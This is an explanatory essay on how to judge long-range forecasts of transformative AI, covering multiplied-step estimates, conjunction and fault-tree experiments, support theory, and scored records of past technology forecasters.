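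These rules limit what the narrow-guess critique can establish. "AI will transform society by 2060" cannot be more likely than "something will transform society by 2060", but the gap between them may be small or large. If AI has a two-thirds chance of transforming society by 2100, as Karnofsky estimates, and some other advance has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance of a transformation from any source is about 73%, only six or seven points above the chance from AI alone. If AI had just a 10% chance, the chance from any source would be 28%, nearly three times as high. A critic therefore needs evidence about AI itself to get from "AI is one name among many" to "AI is unlikely".

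The critique weakens forecasts that require a particular design, company, date and order of events, and any claim that nothing except AI could transform society. It has much less force against the claim that AI of some kind will do so. That claim would be wrong if only another technology transformed society, but many approaches to AI could make it right, including larger language models, systems that learn from experience in the physical world, simulations of the brain and methods nobody has tried.

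### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the multiplication rule in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) to argue that most forecasters were far too confident about AI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

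The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned "human cost" into $25 an hour, including the cost of training and of a robot body where the work needs one. They also required companies to have deployed it at scale by 2043. They then listed ten events that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the others before it had occurred:

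| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
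| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising one | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1%, and the last five to about 38%. The cost step is the least likely, at 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years, so AGI would have to use only about a thousandth of the brain's computation to close the remaining gap. They thought it 80% likely that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. A bell curve fitted to that range, on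 a scale of powers of ten, puts about 17% of the probability below a thousandth, which is close to their 16%.

Their estimate of the brain's computing power is high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. Moving the bell curve down by five powers of ten to allow for this raises the probability of the cost step from 16% to about 74%, but it raises the total only to about 1.8%, because the total also depends on nine other steps.

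Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result depends heavily on their strict definition. They listed developments that would not meet it on their own, including vehicles that automate every driving job, and AI as intelligent as a person that writes well-cited scientific papers but costs too much to use widely. Several of these together might well have effects as large as the industrial revolution's. They also expected "stunning advancements" in AI within 20 years and thought that AGI meeting their definition was rather likely by 2100. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Karnofsky's estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century.

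### The objection to multiplying steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a forecaster who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success give a combined chance of just under 11%. They said such a result would be misleading if the forecaster treated the steps as independent when success at one makes the next more likely, or overlooked other ways of reaching the goal.

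In August 2015, the American election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and suggested that a 50% chance at each would leave him with about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. That one result can't prove the forecast wrong, but the reasoning was weak because a candidate who survives five stages has shown strengths that should help him through the sixth. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

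Gwern's essay *Technology Forecasting* illustrates the other mistake with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. A critic might assign a 10% chance to each of four steps and multiply them to get one in ten thousand: the person dies in a hospital, is preserved within hours, the storage company survives, and doctors can regrow a body. That is the chance of one particular story, and it is lower than the chance that cryonics works, because people can die outside a hospital, another organisation can take over the storage, and a patient might not need a regrown body.

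Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommended Gwern's essay and claimed to have avoided both mistakes. They did raise some probabilities to allow for success at earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They also kept the steps general and did not assume any particular algorithm. They acknowledged one technical commitment, that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips. This seems reasonable given how long a replacement would take to develop and manufacture.

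Some of their steps are easier to bypass than they suggest. AGI might learn no faster than a person and still spread quickly, because a company could train one system for several years and then copy it. Robots are necessary under the contest's definition, but AI that did only office work and research could change the economy without them. War can also speed up a technology, as it did with the atomic bomb. These objections justify a higher figure, though perhaps not a very high one. If a more optimistic reader assigned 95%, 80%, 74%, 80% and 70% to the five technical steps and left the other five unchanged, the combined probability would be about 12%, near the bottom of the judges' range.

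Nobody can know how the ten steps will turn out before 2043, unless AGI arrives first, but some of the evidence behind them has already changed. To support their doubts about algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had worked for 14 years without matching human drivers. By 2025 Waymo was selling more than 200,000 driverless rides a week in several American cities, and it had published its own analysis showing far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This seriously weakens one of their main examples, although it does not show that driverless cars are as cheap as human drivers.

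Running AI has also become much cheaper. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4 in 2023, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in 2025. Neither model could do nearly all human work, so the hourly price of a system that can is still unknown. Much of the saving probably came from better software, so it does not contradict their forecast for hardware.

The lack of a derailment so far should only slightly raise the odds of avoiding one by 2043. The forecast put the combined chance that war, pandemics and depressions would not derail progress by then at about 60%. If that risk were spread evenly over the period, getting from 2023 to late 2026 without a derailment would raise the figure to about 65%. The forecast also had the danger of war growing as AGI came closer, in which case the quiet early years should raise the figure by even less.

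### Forecasting the function and leaving the device open

Gwern's broader point is that showing one design won't work doesn't show that its goal is impossible. A critic of the Montgolfier brothers' balloon or the Wright brothers' aeroplane could have correctly shown that neither would ever fly like a bird, but that had no bearing on whether people would fly. Unlike an engineer, who has to care about every part of a particular machine, a forecaster has to ask whether any machine will do the job, including machines that use none of those parts. Physicists could have proved that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but computers kept improving because engineers switched to transistors.

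Gwern allows two exceptions. A law of physics may rule out every design at once, or every design may depend on the same difficult step. People who argue that AI can never be dangerous sometimes claim the first exception. They point out that certain mathematical problems probably require impossible amounts of computation in the worst case, for machines and people alike. Gwern replies that an AI system could avoid the worst cases, accept approximate answers or rearrange the problem. The computing costs in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper are a better candidate for the second exception, because every design needs hardware to run on.

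The possibility of alternative designs also supports a distant forecast more than a near one. Proof that language models cannot become AGI would seriously weaken a forecast of AGI by 2028, since few other methods could be ready in time. It would weaken a forecast for 2060 much less, because researchers would have decades to try something else.

S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention, reached a similar conclusion in *The Prediction of Invention* (1937). He argued that many equivalent inventions can usually serve the same function, so a forecaster can predict the function more safely than the device. Also in 1937, the United States government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a large study of future technology. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) reports that the sociologist William Ogburn directed the research for that study.

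For example, a forecaster in 1937 could reasonably have expected that pilots would soon be able to land in fog, since airlines and air forces badly wanted them to. Over the next decade, engineers developed radio beams that guided pilots to the runway, controllers with radar talked them down, and crews at British airfields burned petrol beside the runway to clear the fog. A forecaster who had named just one of these methods could easily have chosen badly.

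For AI, the equivalent is to forecast a function such as automated scientific research. Karnofsky comes close to this by focusing on PASTA, his term for AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He names AI but leaves its design open, whereas a forecast that left the means fully open would count any source of equally rapid research.

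Gilfillan's method works better for unknown devices than for unknown functions. A forecaster using it in 1937 could list things people already wanted, such as safe landings, cheap power and cures for infections, and expect inventors to provide many of them by unforeseen means. He would not have listed a machine for reading the sequence of a person's DNA, because biologists did not yet know that genes are made of DNA. Forecasts of automated research can make the same kind of omission, since the most important change of the century may come from something nobody yet knows to want.

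## Experiments on how people judge detailed stories and missing possibilities

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether added detail makes a forecast seem more likely. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios (detailed stories of possible futures) in their work.

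One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the two events together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.) The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because relations are suspended whenever both happen.

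The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They put the chance that American oil consumption would fall by 30% in 1983 at 0.22%, but the chance of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a similar test on 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused a flood with that death toll.

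Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But people usually read forecasts this way. Someone reading a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the economy does not normally also see the outcome stated without the details.

### Why a cause makes an outcome seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A diplomatic break would have seemed quite possible if Soviet troops had entered Poland. That impression would raise people's estimate of the chance that both events would happen, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

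They tested the importance of the causal link with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that "Mr. F." had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. Another group saw a version that paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr. G. The probability of each event was the same as before, but only 29% made the mistake.

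Adding a cause to a story makes it seem more likely, and the effect is greatest when the cause is plausible but does not come to mind unprompted. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. On average, they ranked "he killed one of his employees" as less likely than "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

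These results show that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimate is wrong. Suppose a well-informed analyst in 1982 put the chance of an invasion of Poland at 2%, and the chance that a diplomatic break would follow an invasion at 20%. The chance of both would be 0.4%, so 0.14% for a break from any cause would be too low. In that case, the story about Poland would have reminded the forecasters of a possibility they had overlooked.

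The same could be true of AI. A reader might give an AI scenario a 20% chance and "something will transform the economy by 2040" only 10%. She has certainly made a mistake, but she may have thought of too few ways for the economy to change. A critic can't simply assume that the scenario's probability should be cut to 10%.

### Linda and the dispute over wording

In their best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

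The students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, and 16% rated her as less likely.

They also ran a betting game that avoided the word "probable". Students chose one of several colour sequences and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does, but the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

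Some psychologists still thought that wording explained much of the effect. "Probable" can mean "plausible" or "well supported" in everyday speech, and people guess which meaning a questioner intends. These critics pointed to a result in Tversky and Kahneman's own paper. Students estimated what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The combination got the higher figure from 65% of students, but from only 25% when students estimated the number of men out of 100 instead. That rate dropped to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

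Tversky and Kahneman believed that asking students to count people helps them see that one group contains the other, whereas the critics argued that "how many" has only one meaning. In 2001 Kahneman and one of the critics, Ralph Hertwig, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. People still made the error in some versions of the counting question, and Kahneman and Hertwig continued to disagree about why.

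The dispute matters less for the Istanbul experiment, because the forecasters had to choose a percentage from a scale. But the critics are right that a specific statement can be better in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman themselves note that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", even though it is less likely to come true. Someone may therefore have good reason to prefer a forecast about AI to one about "some technology", provided she doesn't also think it more probable.

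Expertise in a subject did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, or another condition, by how likely they were. On average, 91% of their rankings put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, but only when the overlap between the options was easy to see. In a simple version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

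Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce these errors, so the percentages do not measure how often people make them in ordinary life. The results do show that experience in forecasting or medicine is not enough to prevent them.

### The car that will not start

People also misjudge possibilities left off a list. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to set out everything that could make a system fail, with one branch for each type of cause. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The tree's last branch, "all other problems", is a residual category, which covers everything not listed elsewhere.

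Some participants saw the full tree and estimated how many starting failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a tree with three branches missing. Their average answers were:

| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Starting system | 20% | Omitted |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Ignition system | 14% | Omitted |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Vandalism | 5% | Omitted |
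| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Removing branches from the diagram does not change how often cars fail for those reasons, so all of those failures should have moved to "all other problems", raising its share from 8% to 47%. Its share rose only to 14%, and most of the difference went to the remaining named branches.

Experienced mechanics did better, but even their estimates for "all other problems" grew only about half as much as they should have. People also judged a branch more important when Fischhoff and colleagues divided it into two. Adding detail to the tree without dividing its main branches made little difference.

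A list of technologies that might transform society is also a kind of tree. If it names AI, fusion power and genetic engineering and ends with "anything else", readers will probably underestimate the chance of the last entry. They may also overestimate the chance of AI, as the participants did with the battery.

Forgetting is only one possible reason for the car result. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three:

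- Availability: causes that are out of sight do not come to mind.
- Ambiguity: people are unsure where a missing cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see, such as a starter fault under "battery".
- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Ambiguity could be a particular problem with AI because its contribution is hard to separate from that of other technologies. A large share for AI might therefore reflect a broad definition of AI as well as neglect of the alternatives.

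Later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirmed that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. The effect also extends beyond cars. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported it among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a single explanation for many of these results. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone judges whether A or B is true, and exactly one of them must be, the theory gives

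judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Tversky and Koehler use "unpacking" to mean replacing a general description with a list of its parts. Unpacking usually increases the description's support because it reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid.

In one of their studies, people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. Other participants gave average estimates of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes", but their estimates add up to 73%.

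People might take a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is common. Tversky and Koehler removed any such hint by asking participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had exactly that many children. The average answers for the ten digits still added up to well over 100%.

Unpacking also affects how much probability experts give to possibilities that are not on a list. In another experiment, hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some gave probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50% on average. Others, who saw three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

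A made-up example shows how this could affect a debate about AI. Suppose someone has to judge whether AI or something else will be first to transform society. She assigns a support of 60 to AI and 40 to "something else", which gives AI a 60% chance. A critic unpacks "something else" into fusion power, drugs that slow ageing, engineered organisms and all remaining technologies. If this doubles its support to 80, AI's share falls to 60/140, or 43%. A defender could reply by unpacking AI into language models, robots and simulated brains. If that raises AI's support to 100, its share rises to 100/180, or 56%, even though neither the critic nor the defender has offered new evidence about technology.

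Long lists of dangers can have a similar effect. If a writer asks readers to judge the risks from AI-designed viruses, automated hacking, autonomous weapons and loss of control one at a time, the total will probably be higher than if the writer asks about "a catastrophe caused by AI". The higher total could be closer to the truth if the general question led readers to forget some of the dangers. It could also be too high, as in the telephone experiment, where people's estimates of the share of couples with each number of children added up to more than 100%.

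Listing examples of a category doesn't always make people judge it more likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "disease". The rare examples seem to have drawn their attention away from the common ones. A critic who illustrates "unknown advances" with antigravity and time travel may therefore persuade readers that unknown advances are unlikely.

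The formula is only approximately right. It implies that if one group judges the probability of A and another the probability of not-A, their average judgments should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for them. So even on a simple yes-or-no question about transformative AI, forecasters might imply a different probability of arrival if they were asked to estimate the chance that it will not arrive.

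### From cars to centuries

Taken at face value, the conjunction and fault-tree experiments favour the narrow-guess critique. A vivid story can make an AI transformation seem too likely, and a short list can leave too little room for other technologies. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce, and underrate one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A transformation by an unforeseen technology is the second kind of outcome. But the unpacking results show that critics can create the opposite bias by listing enough alternatives.

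The best evidence that these effects matter outside the laboratory comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. These experts were forecasting developments in their own field over several years, which is much closer to AI forecasting than answering a question about Linda.

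We can only infer that readers or writers of AI scenarios make the same errors to the same degree. Most of the experiments took a few minutes, and participants couldn't do research or argue with a colleague. A forecaster who spends months on a scenario has time to notice that the probabilities of its steps multiply to a small number. But she could also become attached to her story in that time, so it is hard to know whether she would do better or worse than the analysts in Istanbul.

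Long-range forecasts can also miss inventions that nobody has thought of yet, a kind of ignorance that the car experiment did not test. The participants who saw the shortened tree had mostly heard of ignition systems and vandals, so a reminder would have been enough for them to recognise these causes, but nobody can remind a forecaster of an unknown invention. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein could calculate that "all other problems" should have risen to 47% because they knew which branches they had removed and had another group's estimates for them. Nobody can make that calculation for a forecast for 2100, because the missing technologies are unknown.

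## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Researchers have scored some older technology forecasts whose target dates have passed. The success rates they report for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%, and much of that variation comes from differences in scoring rules. The scores cover only the technologies that forecasters named, which matters for the narrow-guess critique because omitting a major technology, such as the atomic bomb, doesn't lower a forecaster's score.

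### Warfare in 2020

The highest-scoring set of forecasts is the 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 that Kott and Perconti took from 1990s sources. They recruited ten assessors, all senior civilian scientists with the US Army who had doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. The assessors judged only statements in fields they knew, and at least four of them judged each statement. A statement scored 1 if it was entirely true and 0 if it was not true at all, with steps in between. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

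The mean score was 0.76. Since 71 of the 81 statements ended with a plain 0 or 1, roughly three quarters of them came true. The scores varied a good deal by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
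| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in view | 0.50 |

The first three types deal mainly with information, and their 38 statements averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 statements about physical technologies. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as true, the forecasters were right on 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 tries.

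The low score for weapons is partly due to contradictory forecasts in the list. One source predicted that aircraft would carry lasers powerful enough to shoot down other aircraft, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns contradicted each other in a similar way. Only one forecast in each pair could be right, so at least two of the nine weapons forecasts had to be wrong.

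Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed the caveats from those they kept. If a writer said technology X was possible by 2020 if research went well, they recorded a prediction that X would be available by then. They therefore scored careful writers on stronger claims than those writers had made. Leaving out the vague statements probably lowered the score too, because a statement like "growing role of information" would easily have counted as correct.

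A more serious problem is that some of the forecasts were easy. A 1996 source predicted stealthy cruise missiles, but the US Air Force already had one by then. Few people in 1999 would have disputed that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti had no record of what an ordinary well-informed officer would have guessed at the time, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.76 score reflects foresight. The score is good evidence that writers in the 1990s could tell which existing lines of work would lead to usable equipment, but much weaker evidence that they could foresee new lines of work.

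Kott and Perconti also report that 72 of the 81 statements (89%) pointed to fields where researchers had made significant progress and were still active. This is a lenient test, because a field can stay promising for decades without ever producing a working technology.

### Why the success rates differ

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes his method. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" down to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least as good as the second-best grade, which was for a good prediction that had come true.

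About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. As in the military study, forecasts about information technologies did best. Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that computers and communications equipment had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

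Kott and Perconti compare their result with two other studies. Fye and colleagues examined forecasts that gave a year for a technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. Between 38% and 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at longer horizons. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981, nine of things that would happen by 2011 and nine of things that would not, and found that 13 were right.

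| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | A working system anywhere in the world by 2020 | 76% (mean score) |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | The development happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Albright | 33 years | An average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event fell within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | 14% |

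Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010. Because the horizon is 20 years, Fye and colleagues would accept any arrival date from 2004 to 2016. Kott and Perconti set only a deadline, so they would accept any date up to 2010. If the technology arrived in 2000, the forecast would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's. If it arrived in 2014, the results would be reversed. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecaster who gives a distant deadline for something nearly ready can hardly fail.

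The drop from 38% to 14% is more informative than the gap between studies, since Fye and colleagues used the same rule at every horizon. Long-range forecasts did much worse even though the rule allowed them an error of about 6 years either way at 20 years, compared with 18 months at 5 years. But the 14% success rate counts technologies that arrived at the wrong time as failures, along with those that never came. Fye and colleagues also left out horizons of more than 20 years because they had so few, so their figure does not contradict a study of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead.

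The result of 13 out of 18 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But large changes in health care are uncommon, so a person who expected few of them might also have done well.

Most forecasts of transformative AI set a deadline, as Kott and Perconti's forecasts did. If transformative AI arrived in 2035, a forecast that it would arrive by 2060 would count as a success, but by Fye and colleagues' standard that forecast would have been far too late.

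### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

Karnofsky wanted a test closer to his own forecasts about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen had challenged people who make such forecasts to check how well earlier thinkers had done, without picking those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous because of their stories.

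Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and none of their fiction. They marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and estimated how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the totals for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table below leaves out the ambiguous predictions. Its column on wider effects is the total minus the predictions about technical capability.

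| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Its wider effects | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that Asimov and the other two writers it covers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

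Karnofsky considers the record fine. He finds Asimov's correct predictions impressive, Heinlein's mostly obvious, and Clarke's somewhere in between. The three novelists were making casual remarks, whereas he and his colleagues spent thousands of hours on AI and trained themselves in calibration. He argues that even if their forecasts are no better than Asimov's, a hit rate of around half on difficult questions is enough to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

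The figures are less reliable than they look. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb's researchers usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Asimov also had 14 ambiguous cases, and his overall rate would fall to 35% if they were all counted as wrong or rise to 56% if they were all counted as right. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has no benchmark for a good score and that other people might judge the same predictions differently.

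The column on wider effects also complicates his argument, because all three writers predicted a technology's economic or cultural effects less accurately than its capabilities. A forecast of transformative AI is mainly about effects, so the lower figures are the better comparison. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on wide reading, that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be feasible but too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences. A commenter there cites airships. Inventors had the idea in the seventeenth century and flew a prototype in the nineteenth, but nearly everyone who described how airships would change war and travel was wrong.

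Professional futurists may have done worse than the novelists. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil, who believes that technology improves at an ever faster rate, made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky cites two assessments of them. About as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Of the 2019 predictions, 52% were flatly false, and those that were false or weakly false outnumbered the others by almost three to one.

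Kurzweil's admirers have credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. A sceptical reader checked the same list against events and arrived at 7%. The scores clearly depend heavily on the scorer's judgement, so neither means much without the verdicts on individual predictions. Some of Kurzweil's predictions were indisputably wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise did not speed up.

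The same sceptic graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. He refused to score predictions that something "may" happen, since nothing could make them false, whereas Kott and Perconti turned such statements into firm predictions. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan's record consists largely of cautious bets against other people's bold claims, so the score is little evidence of whether he could have named an important new technology.

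### Why old forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for past studies that could show how far ahead people can forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that he could learn little from them, including all four in the table above. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts from Fye's research team, but its results were hard to learn from too.

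Vague wording often made forecasts hard to check. In 1964 forecasters expected a central store of data "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 forecast predicted 400 cities with more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year. The easiest forecasts to judge were usually statistical projections, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people by 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

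Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Kahn and Wiener are among the few who gave some indication, writing that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the statements on their list. They also made a second list of 25 less likely innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the first 100 above 83%. If they gave each of those 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

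Karnofsky replies that badly overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that come true fairly often. That is a reasonable defence of reading Kahn and Wiener for ideas, but not of relying on a forecaster's probabilities. Karnofsky's own claims about AI are stated as probabilities, so this defence does not cover them.

Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. Many of the studies seem to have had no definite plan for checking their forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies ever checked them. He also could not compare most of the results with those of a simple method, such as extending the current trend. It is also unclear how well these findings apply to people who forecast differently today.

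Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems in a small side project on world politics. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for numerical probabilities that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The longest forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the scores in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

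Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097 and did no better than the rest, who scored 0.092. Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders. So expertise can help with 25-year forecasts, but only on some questions.

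Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The samples were tiny, and the participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

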